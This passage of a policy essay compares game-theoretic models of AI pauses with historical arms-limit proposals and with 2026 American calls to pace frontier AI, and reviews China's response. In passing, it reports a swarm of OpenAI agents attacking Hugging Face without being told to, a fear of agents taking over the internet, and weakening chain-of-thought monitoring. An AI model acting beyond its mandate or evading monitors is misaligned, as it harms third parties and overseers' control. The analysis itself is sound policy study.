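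Hawks could answer that a mutual pause would not freeze the ranking in practice. If nobody can verify what happens in Chinese data centres, as David Sacks maintains, then only the United States would pause, and the follower would gain as it would from any unilateral pause by the leader. This is a serious objection to signing such an agreement, but it depends on how well inspections work, and it would apply to any country whose data centres the United States could not inspect.

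Real strategists may also dislike a frozen ranking more than the model's follower does. The model fixes the gap at the start, but a government that expected to be stronger in ten years would give up more by pausing than its present chance of winning suggests.

### Gambling, trading and stopping first

A follower that cannot get acceptable terms may take bigger risks instead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they understand it better. Winning is worth 0, a shared disaster −1, and losing −e, where e is the enmity between the two states (between 0 and 1).

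A follower waits if it is far behind or doesn't much mind losing. But if enmity is high and its less advanced technology works fairly well, it deploys early and accepts the extra risk. The paper compares this follower to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. If the follower catches up, it becomes more careful because it can get the same performance more safely.

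Making the technology safer can make disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, the follower holds back as long as deploying the most powerful version it can build carries a risk of disaster above about 17%. If research brings the risk just below that level, the follower goes ahead, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Sharing safety methods with a rival may therefore do harm, though this effect disappears once the technology is safe enough.

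A leader might also share technology with a follower that agrees to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, examines a bargain modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, in which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. In the paper's version, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, and the follower does no research of its own, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

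In the main example, a follower that is one discovery behind refuses a pause because it still has a good chance of winning. When it is two behind, both sides agree to pause. When it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it no longer fears being overtaken. If losing the race is less damaging, the follower would accept a pause at any distance, but the leader would always refuse.

In this model, sharing technology can secure an agreement when cash payments would fail. A leader that paid cash would pull further ahead and eventually have no reason to keep paying, so a follower that foresaw this would not sign. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

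In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gives the follower access to technology in exchange for restraint, so a government that asks for access could be serious about a deal. China has asked for open-source AI and an end to technology barriers, but it has not publicly offered to stop developing frontier AI in return. Without such an offer, its requests look more like ordinary trade demands.

One argument from online forums on AI risk holds that a follower should sometimes stop first, without waiting for an agreement. If the follower has no chance of catching up, racing only pushes the leader to hurry. If it visibly stops, the leader can be more careful. Stopping helps the follower even if the leader is unlikely to slow down, because any reduction in the risk of disaster benefits it.

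The argument holds only under demanding conditions. The follower must prefer living under the leader's dominance to a takeover by AI, and must gain nothing useful from coming second. The leader must be able to see whether the follower has started again, and must be sure of staying ahead if it has.

Roussel and colleagues' payoffs support a version of this in which the follower still has a small chance. With the gap at 0.2 and C at 1, the leader races if the follower races and pauses if the follower pauses. If the follower moves first and the leader can see its move, the follower can choose between a mutual race worth −0.05 to it and a mutual pause worth 0.12. It should therefore pause, even though it would race if its choice could not influence the leader.

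The result reverses if the leader is more worried. With C at 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower does better by racing. An obviously frightened leader removes the follower's reason to stop, which is one of the better reasons for hawks to dislike American calls for a slowdown.

### When the two sides see different dangers

In all these calculations, both states have the same view of the danger. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work give each state its own belief about C. They note that a RAND Corporation model by Lisa Abraham and others already accounts for beliefs about costs.

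The existing formulas are enough for a first look, because each state's thresholds depend only on its own C. In the next table, the gap stays at 0.2 and each state knows how the other sees the danger. A C of 1 represents a government that is fairly calm about losing control of AI, and a C of 5 represents a frightened one.

| Leader's C | Follower's C | Stable outcome if a pause keeps the ranking | Stable outcome if a pause splits the gains equally |
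|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 5 | 1 | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
| 1 | 5 | Both pause or both race | Both race |
| 5 | 5 | Both pause | Both pause |

Whether a pause holds depends mostly on the fears of the side that its terms disadvantage. If only the leader is frightened, it cannot get the follower to respect a pause that keeps the leader ahead, but it can hold the follower to an equal split. If only the follower is frightened, it can hope for a pause that keeps the leader ahead, but it has no chance of an equal split.

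Hawks warn about the second row, where the ranking is frozen and Americans worry and stop while China continues. They tend to overlook the third row, where China is frightened, the United States is fairly calm, and a call for a mutual pause could be sincere, but trust is the obstacle. With these numbers, the leader should pause if it sees at least a 14% chance that the follower will pause too. The follower needs to see at least a 38% chance that the leader will pause, because it has more to fear if the other side races alone.

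Disagreement about how likely a disaster is can matter as much as disagreement about how bad it would be. If the follower thought racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, with the same gain in speed, it would respect a frozen ranking only if its C were above 12.7. A government could therefore believe that losing human control would be terrible and still race because it thought this was unlikely to happen.

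Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize the danger, and that a moratorium may therefore be closer to states' self-interest than most people assume. Their evidence comes mainly from the United States and Britain, and includes open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, a Biden executive order and the creation of national AI safety institutes. The declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit is a partial exception. But under a pause that preserves the ranking of powers, the trailing power's beliefs matter most, and American polls don't measure those.

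The models also exclude some views that a government might hold. Stafford and colleagues assume that both states consider a shared disaster worse than losing. If Chinese or American leaders thought the other side's victory would be just as bad, fear of disaster would restrain them much less.

The kind of pause a trailing power accepts could reveal something about its beliefs. Even a trailing power with little fear of AI would gladly join a pause under an equal split, so joining would be weak evidence of fear. Such a power might also accept a pause that froze the current ranking if it expected to cheat. But if a trailing power accepted a frozen ranking along with inspections good enough to catch cheating, a wish to catch up would be a poor explanation.

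## Leaders and laggards that proposed arms limits before AI

The hawks' reading of Beijing relies on the rule of thumb that countries ask for restraint when they are behind. Governments proposed limits on weapons long before AI, and in several cases historians know who was ahead and a fair amount about what each side hoped to gain. Russia was behind when it called for a disarmament conference in 1898, which fits the rule. But Britain was ahead when it proposed a pause in battleship building in 1912. The United States was ahead, or could soon have been, when it proposed limits on battleships in 1921, atomic bombs in 1946 and biological weapons in 1969.

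### Russia and the Hague Conference

On 24 August 1898 Russia's foreign minister, Count Muraviev, told the ambassadors in St Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted an international conference to halt the growth of armaments. The historian Geoffrey Best writes in *Peace conferences and the century of total war* that ministers in other capitals at once asked what Russia stood to gain. He answers that Russia was trying to modernise its industry and felt the cost of weapons more than its main rivals, Germany and Austria-Hungary. He adds that Russia would have liked to avoid matching the new artillery that Austria-Hungary was giving its army.

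In 1907, the St Petersburg correspondent of London's Daily Telegraph reported a more detailed story. According to *New Light on the Peace Conference* (1907), a summary of his report in the New Zealand newspaper Wairarapa Age, Germany and France had finished buying better guns, and Russia and Austria-Hungary both faced the same expense. Russia's war minister, General Kuropatkin, pointed out that if both countries bought the guns, their relative strength would stay the same. He suggested that Russia and Austria-Hungary agree not to buy them.

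Sergei Witte, the finance minister, objected that the Austrians would refuse and that the offer would make Russia look short of money. He proposed instead that Russia invite all the powers to spend less. Witte's objection fits Kydd's model, in which a rival should take an offer of a truce as a sign of weakness and race harder. An appeal to the whole world for peace hid Russia's problem better than a private offer to Vienna would have.

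In a fuller version of the story, Witte also said he would find the money if the army really needed the guns, so Russia may have been unwilling to pay rather than unable. Austria-Hungary was already re-equipping according to Best, but still hesitating according to the newspaper. The newspaper's version, which flatters Witte, seems to come from Witte himself.

The Russian agenda, reproduced in *The Czar and Disarmament*, proposed a fixed period in which no country would increase its forces or military budget, and a ban on new firearms and more powerful explosives. *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986) reports that the Russians did not want to reduce existing armaments or upset the balance of power. If Germany already had its new guns, this mutual pause would have spared Russia a race with Austria-Hungary but left Russia behind Germany. So even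 in the case that best fits the rule, the trailing power was not asking for a chance to catch up with the leader.

Saving money was probably not the Tsar's only motive, and Best thinks his motives were mixed. Ivan Bloch, a Russian railway magnate, had just published a book arguing that new weapons made war pointless and unthinkable, and Best reports that the Tsar had seen a copy, probably from Witte. The Russian historian Istyagin, who used new archive material, writes that the campaign for the proposals included the argument that a world war would be disastrous for everyone who took part. Diplomats can use such an argument without believing it, and a government could have proposed the same freeze because it feared a great war or merely to save money.

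Twenty-six states met at The Hague in 1899. The Russian delegates complained about the cost of arms, and the German delegates replied that Germany could afford both weapons and social welfare. When inspection came up, a Dutch delegate said it would insult states to suppose they might break their word. The conference agreed only that limits on military budgets were "extremely desirable".

The conference did, however, set up a permanent court of arbitration and a procedure for investigating international incidents. In 1904 Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia used the new procedure and avoided a serious crisis. A sceptic in 1898 could have been right about the guns and still have underestimated how useful the conference would be.

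### Churchill's naval holiday

Britain launched 29 modern capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) between 1908 and 1912, and Germany launched 17, according to the historian John H. Maurer (2014). Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, wanted to keep that lead. In March 1912 he told Parliament that Britain would build two ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. In the same speech he offered a "holiday" in which Britain would drop five ships if Germany dropped the three it planned for 1913.

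He repeated the offer twice in 1913, this time with four British ships against two German ones. He said it would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

The holiday would have left Britain's lead over Germany almost unchanged. Among ships launched since 1908, Britain led by 1.71 to one. If both countries had built the ships covered by the first offer, the ratio would have been 1.70. The later offer was slightly better for Germany, because building four British ships and two German ones would have raised the ratio to 1.74.

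Churchill clearly wanted to make Germany give up the race. He told a newspaper editor that British shipbuilding would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". He also needed to satisfy his own Liberal Party. Many of its members hated the expense, and David Lloyd George, the finance minister, called the arms race "organised insanity". Yet Churchill had said since 1908 that the two countries had nothing to fight about, and the German ambassador reported that he was serious about the naval holiday. These motives are compatible, because Churchill hoped that Germany would prefer cooperation once it saw it could not catch up.

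Germany was behind, so by the hawks' rule it should have welcomed the offer. But Kaiser Wilhelm replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. According to *Britain and Germany*, a press cable of the time, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament in April 1913 that the offer was a great step forward and that Germany would wait for concrete proposals. Maurer calls the demand for a formal proposal disingenuous, because the German government was privately telling the British government that it wanted to hear no more about the idea.

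German leaders wanted a political understanding with Britain before they would limit their fleet. If The Economist's sources are right, Beijing set a similar condition over export controls at the 2024 Geneva talks.

The British ambassador in Berlin reported that the Germans thought Churchill had "something up his sleeve". According to the Auckland Star's *Holiday Proposal* (1913), some German newspapers claimed that the proposed pause was meant to let shipyards, presumably British ones, catch up on late orders, while German yards that were short of work would have to close. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who had built up the German fleet, thought the British wanted to make Germans sick of it.

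Some in London were suspicious too. Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the Foreign Office, considered any negotiation with "so unscrupulous an adversary" highly dangerous. Other critics feared that by repeating the offer, Churchill would convince the Germans that Britain was tiring of the race.

The German government was more divided than its answer suggests. Bethmann Hollweg and the foreign office were willing to build fewer ships in return for better relations with Britain. The treasury secretary resigned in 1912 over the navy's budget, and in 1913 Tirpitz worried that parliament was becoming more open to a naval holiday. Churchill's offer might have helped the navy's opponents, but the Kaiser supported Tirpitz, who publicly rejected the idea in February 1914.

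### The Washington Naval Conference

After the First World War, the three largest naval powers were Britain, the United States and Japan. Britain had the most capital ships, but the United States had fifteen new ones under construction. On 12 November 1921, at the opening of a conference in Washington, US secretary of state Charles Evans Hughes surprised delegates with a detailed plan. All three countries would stop building capital ships for ten years, abandon those already under construction and scrap many old ones.

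The whole plan covered 66 ships totaling 1,878,043 tons, counting unfinished ships at their planned size, according to The Tampa Times. The Spectator (1921) gives the number of ships each country would keep, and another article in the same issue details Japan's share.

| Country | Ships to scrap | Tonnage to scrap | Share of total tonnage | Capital ships kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 45% | 18 |
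| Britain | 19 | 583,375 | 31% | 22 |
| Japan | 17 | 448,928 | 24% | 10 |

After ten years the countries could replace old ships, up to 500,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and about 300,000 for Japan. The conference became known for this 5:5:3 ratio. The final treaty, signed in February 1922, raised the limits slightly but kept the ratio.

Cost was a large part of the American motive. Harding and Hughes both dwelt on it in their opening speeches (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921). President Harding said that even without finer sentiments, "the cold, hard facts of excessive cost" would be reason enough. Hughes warned that people might rise up against burdens they could no longer bear. He also recalled the failure at The Hague and said that the time for general resolutions had passed.

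The plan also locked in an American advantage. Hughes based the limits on existing naval strength, and the ratio left Japan with three-fifths of the American tonnage. But the United States would scrap new ships that would have totalled 618,000 tons, more than twice Japan's 289,100 tons. If Washington had cared only about its lead, it could have finished its ships before proposing a freeze, unless it doubted that Congress would keep paying for them.

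Japan accepted third place partly because the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. In a war, the larger American fleet would therefore have had to fight far from secure harbours. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a follower may refuse a pause that simply freezes the ranking. The agreement on bases gave Japan better terms without changing the number of ships.

The Washington Naval Treaty restrained battleship building for more than a decade. Japan, no longer willing to be the third-ranked naval power, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. Its limits did not remove the rivalry that eventually led to war in the Pacific.

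### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That June, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority's inspectors would have access to every country, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

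The timing of the Baruch Plan favoured Washington. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. Even after disposing of them, the Americans would still have known how to build more. Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make the American monopoly permanent.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which all countries would first ban and destroy atomic bombs and then discuss inspections. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so the trailing power was asking the leader to disarm while offering very little that anyone could check. This counterproposal fits the hawks' picture better than Russia's call for the Hague Conference did.

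American motives were mixed. The officials and scientists who developed the ideas behind the Baruch Plan expected the American atomic monopoly to end and feared what an arms race would do to everyone. President Truman shared some of that fear, but he also told Baruch that the United States should not give up its weapons until it was sure others could not arm.

Neither government conceded enough to make a deal possible, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Inspections were a particular problem. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring good enough to catch cheating often reveals too much about a country's defences.

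### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The American programme was large and had tested its weapons extensively. American officials knew too little about the Soviet programme to say how far ahead the United States was. Nixon did not make his decision conditional on what the Soviet Union did, although he also supported a British proposal for a treaty.

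Nixon's advisers doubted that the United States needed biological weapons when it had nuclear ones to deter an attack. They had also heard the argument that, because biological weapons were cheap, American research might show much poorer countries how to threaten the United States. As the leader in an expensive weapon that few others could afford, the United States had good reason to discourage cheap substitutes.

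Best finds that other successful bans were similarly limited to weapons that the major military powers "could persuade themselves they could do without".

A treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972, with no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged twenty years later. This case strongly supports the hawks' argument, because the leader stopped and its rival used the treaty as cover. The United States lost little militarily, since it did not rely on biological weapons. It could lose much more if China cheated in the same way on an AI agreement, because both governments expect AI to be important to their power.

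### Why leaders propose limits

The leaders' motives fall into four groups, and most of the proposals had more than one.

| Proposal | Lock-in | Saving money | Keeping a cheap weapon from weaker states | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill's holiday | Yes, it kept Britain's lead | Yes | No | Partly, he wanted to avoid a war |
| Washington Conference | Yes towards Japan, less so towards Britain | Yes, a main motive | No | Partly, after the First World War |
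| Baruch Plan | Yes, at least until others accepted controls | No | No, atomic bombs were expensive | Yes |
| Nixon's renunciation | No | A little | Yes | Partly |

A leading power may propose arms limits to lock in its advantage, just as a trailing power may propose them to catch up. Churchill wanted to stop the naval race while Britain was ahead, much as hawks think Beijing wants to stop the AI race before China falls further behind. But a leader would usually want a freeze at current levels and a follower a common ceiling, so the terms of a proposal can be better evidence of motive than the proposer's rank.

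Saving money appeals to both leading and trailing powers. Russia wanted to avoid buying guns, Churchill had to answer to Liberals who resented the cost of battleships, and Harding wanted lower spending after a costly war. A rich country may mind the cost of an arms race more than a poorer one does if its voters would rather spend the money elsewhere.

Fear of the weapon itself played a small part in the offers to limit battleships, because an unused battleship was expensive but did not threaten the country that owned it. That fear was a stronger motive in 1946, when atomic bombs could destroy cities on both sides. An AI that might escape its makers' control would give even the leading power a reason to worry about what it was building.

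### Seeking advantage and still agreeing

Hawks are right that governments use arms control to gain an advantage. John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) makes this point and distinguishes three purposes. Some people want disarmament because they think arms industries and military thinking cause wars. Others want stability, which they hope to get by limiting weapons that reward a surprise attack. The rest want an advantage for countries they trust over countries they consider dangerous. Governments often pursue all three at once.

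Someone may therefore be right to suspect that a proposal serves its author and still learn little about whether to accept it. Maurer describes several ways two governments that both want an advantage can still agree. One side may trick the other, or a leader in political trouble may accept poor terms to gain popularity at home. Each side may also gain something different, as the Americans and Japanese did in 1922. Or the two may disagree about the future, so that each expects the agreement to work out in its favour.

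His main example is the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers, electronics and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet one. They wanted to build twelve ABM sites and opposed any agreement that would prevent this.

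In August 1969, however, the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of the system, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites soon. They still saw the same technological lead but had less chance of using it, so they began to support strict limits, which would hold the Soviet Union to roughly what Congress was willing to fund.

The United States proposed very low limits on missile defenses in April 1970, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle immediately. Then the Senate seemed ready to fund more American sites, and the Pentagon wanted a better deal. It asked for four American sites for every Soviet one, and the negotiators later fell back to two for one. The treaty allowed each country two sites, which they later reduced to one.

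Other American officials supported the treaty because they thought missile defences made nuclear war more likely. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wanted both stability and an advantage. In a May 1969 memo, he hoped for an agreement that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

The officials who wanted an advantage also got permission to continue research and a clause allowing either side to withdraw. They believed the treaty would hold back Soviet missile defences until the United States was ready to build better ones. The United States withdrew after about thirty years. Soviet leaders probably sought an advantage too, although Maurer notes the evidence about their motives is limited.

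The treaty was worth having for those who wanted stability, even though some of the officials behind it hoped to outgrow it. If Beijing also hoped to gain from an AI agreement, that alone would not make it bad for Washington. American negotiators would still need to know what the terms required, whether they could detect cheating, and what would happen if China withdrew.

### How far the cases go

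Leaders have proposed arms limits at least four times, and one such case is enough to refute a strict rule that only trailing powers do so. Trailing powers have also rejected limits. Germany refused a pause in naval construction when it was behind Britain at sea, though it had earlier refused a freeze on land forces, where it was strong. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan and at first rebuffed the American offer to discuss missile defences. These refusals are not very surprising, because leaders tend to propose terms that favour their own position.

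These cases cannot show how often trailing powers are insincere. People looking for examples tend to find famous ones, and a strong country's offer to scrap its ships is more memorable than a weak country's request that its rivals stop building. Estimating this would require a list of arms races in which one side was behind, including those where the trailing power never called for restraint. For each race, a historian would have to establish whether the trailing power called for restraint, what kind, and whether its leaders feared the weapon.

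Even then, it would be hard to tell which calls were sincere. Historians have studied the Tsar's proposal for more than a century and still cannot say how far it was motivated by thrift and how far by fear of war. Outsiders have far fewer documents on China, and the events there are only a few years old.

Russia's example also matches China's official requests less closely than the hawks' argument requires, because Russia proposed a freeze in 1898 and China has not formally proposed one. If it did, the comparison would be more relevant, and American officials would have good reason to ask whether China was struggling to pay for the next round of chips.

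## American calls to slow AI, and the suspicion that they protect a lead

In the second half of 2026, the most prominent requests to slow AI came from people at American companies, which were ahead. The US government refused. Chinese commentators suspected the companies of trying to protect their lead, much as hawks suspected Beijing of calling for restraint to catch up.

### What people at the companies asked for

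On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. It initially had 1,134 signers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party.

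The signers asked Washington to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for preparation, not yet for a slowdown. The signers also wrote that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to stop together.

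OpenAI's chief scientist went further on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become common until companies shared minimum safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. He did not mention China or the American lead.

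Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's main method of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, is becoming less reliable. A company only pretending to worry would have little reason to admit such a specific weakness. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay. On the day of the essay, OpenAI also reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

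*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, set out the most detailed plan and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei thought a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

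He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout, but more slowly.

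Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI.

Amodei attached conditions about China. He wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese companies and better protect American models against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he also wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

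### The US government's refusal

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause in remarks on 8 September. The Center for American Progress quotes him as saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

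The administration held back particular models. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reports. These measures delayed releases but left the companies free to keep building. They also exempted Chinese open-weight models, so for a time the administration restricted American models more than Chinese ones.

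The companies and the government therefore wanted different things, but Chinese strategists may not see it that way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A reader in Beijing who thinks this way could take Amodei's essay as a statement of American strategy, even though the president rejected it.

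### The Chinese response

Chinese distrust of American safety proposals was already common in the spring. In May, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described views its author had heard in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts. Some Chinese observers believed that the United States seeks negotiations to constrain others when it has only a limited lead in a technology, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming.

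Other objections were more practical. A serious inspection would require access to training data, model weights and code, and some Chinese experts feared that American inspectors would use that access to gather intelligence. Many observers doubted that an agreement would survive a change of mood in Congress or a new president. Some also worried that a deal between the two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries.

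As official talks approached in September, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to the Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The warning was about talks between governments, not the American companies' proposals.

A CCTV post from around the start of September, possibly the same one, set two conditions for talks. Negotiators would have to separate real security threats from technological competition, and Washington would have to show that any rules also bound its own companies. According to the Center for American Progress, the post also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. These terms are wary, but they suggest that the Chinese government had not ruled out an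 agreement.

Amodei's essay drew a sharper response. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. It also published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in which Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages".

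David Sacks has claimed that China already rejected a slowdown. If he meant the response to Amodei's essay, he overstated the foreign ministry's position. In the remarks that ABC News and Chen quote, Guo attacked fear-mongering and rivalry but neither accepted nor refused a slower pace. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, and if Xi said it, that would be much closer to a refusal. But an Associated Press report carried by ABC News attributes the phrase to Global Times, which is the more likely source.

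A few days of press coverage can't rule out that an official refused on another occasion or in private. But it is unclear what China would have been refusing, since the plan came from a company executive whose own government had turned it down. The day after Guo spoke, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

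### Testing the Chinese suspicion

Those who suspect that Amodei wants to lock in an American lead infer a motive from an advantage, as the hawks do. Their suspicion can be tested in the same way, by looking at the terms of each proposal.

| Proposal | Likely effect on the US lead over China | Cost to the companies proposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing (July letter) | None until someone uses them | Very small |
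| Voluntary slowdowns until companies share safety standards (Pachocki) | Narrows it if only American companies slow down | Later models |
| Outside evaluators inside companies (Amodei) | Little | Less secrecy |
| Limits on progress within democracies (Amodei) | Narrows it | Slower progress, but for American rivals too |
| Coordination with China (Amodei) | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms |
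| Tighter controls on chips, theft and distillation (Amodei) | Preserves or widens it | Almost none |

Only the last row clearly fits the Chinese suspicion. If Amodei cared only about the American lead, he could have asked for tighter controls and left out the limits on American companies. But a Chinese official would have to judge the whole plan, which Amodei meant to keep the United States ahead. He wrote that pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead.

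Shared safety standards could also favour the leader without naming any country. Only five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times. Standards based on current American practice would therefore require more change from several Chinese companies, which would help the United States keep its lead but might also make Chinese models safer.

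The Chinese suspicion about American motives is better supported than the hawks' charge that Beijing wants to slow American laboratories. Dodge and Hochberg cite no Chinese official for that charge, whereas in May Anthropic's *2028* (2026) said openly that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company supported talks with Chinese experts on safety and thought they would be most productive if the United States had a large advantage. OpenAI has also said that the United States must protect its lead and should work with China on safety.

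Wanting to stay ahead doesn't rule out fear of AI, though. In the same paper, Anthropic argued that a close race would press companies in both countries to release models without enough testing. Amodei also limits any slowdown by democracies to the size of their lead, so a longer lead could allow more time for safety research. He hopes for an extra year or two, but most estimates put the lead at less than a year. Even if China needed a full year to catch up with a halted leader, as the AI Futures Project estimates, democracies acting alone could gain only one year, the low end of what Amodei hopes for.

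A lead of 12 to 24 months would cover the whole delay, so a frightened American company has reason to want the same long lead as an ambitious one. Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that extending the lead would give more time to manage risks and strengthen Washington's position in negotiations. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. China would be just as far behind whatever the reason for the lead, so none of this would reassure Beijing.

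Sacrifices would be better evidence of fear than words. After the incidents of July, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models, but they largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. In a later essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him and agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing when this requires a sacrifice, but says that at other times it does not. Such sacrifices make it more likely that the companies are worried, but they are weaker evidence of what Washington would do with a longer lead.

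Some Americans are also suspicious of the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race between AI companies and is preparing to go public. On this view, a slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead over OpenAI as much as America's lead over China. The title of Leavy's (2026) article, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the opposite charge to the one in Global Times. Each critic is right about part of the plan, since limits within democracies would help China catch up and tighter chip controls would hold it back.

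The pattern that Chinese observers described to Geopolitechs does not fit recent events well. According to Gewirtz, Washington pushed for the 2024 Geneva talks, when the American lead was probably larger than in 2026. Chinese models came close to the best American ones on the Arena in early 2025, yet Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as fairly cold towards safety talks for most of the following year. The administration's interest returned in April 2026 with Mythos, which explains the timing better than a shrinking lead does.

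### Why a leader's promise is hard to believe

Even a sincere American promise might not persuade Beijing. Patell and Guest examine a promise the United States could make not to threaten any rival's survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They study this promise because a rival that did not believe it might start a war to stop the American lead from growing. They stress that nobody knows whether AI could ever give one country that much power.

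Governments usually make a promise believable by making it expensive to break. A president might declare it in public, for instance, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. For this to work,

cost of breaking the promise > gain from breaking it,

and the gain has to be what the most aggressive government a rival can plausibly imagine would see in it. Otherwise an aggressive government could make the promise, behave well for as long as it was weak, and break its word later.

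AI could upset this calculation by shifting the balance of power after a government has made a promise. Breaking a promise to China might bring a country modest gains today, but enormous ones if its AI could defeat every rival. A penalty of many billions of dollars would also look trivial if AI had greatly enlarged the American economy. Voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited, and other countries might have become too weak to retaliate.

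The other problem Patell and Guest describe is that intentions change. A sincere government can lose the next election, and the same leaders may want more once they have more power. No current leader has ever held the kind of advantage AI might bring, so a rival can't learn much from their past behavior. The Chinese observers who doubted that an agreement would survive American politics had a milder version of this worry that doesn't depend on extraordinary AI.

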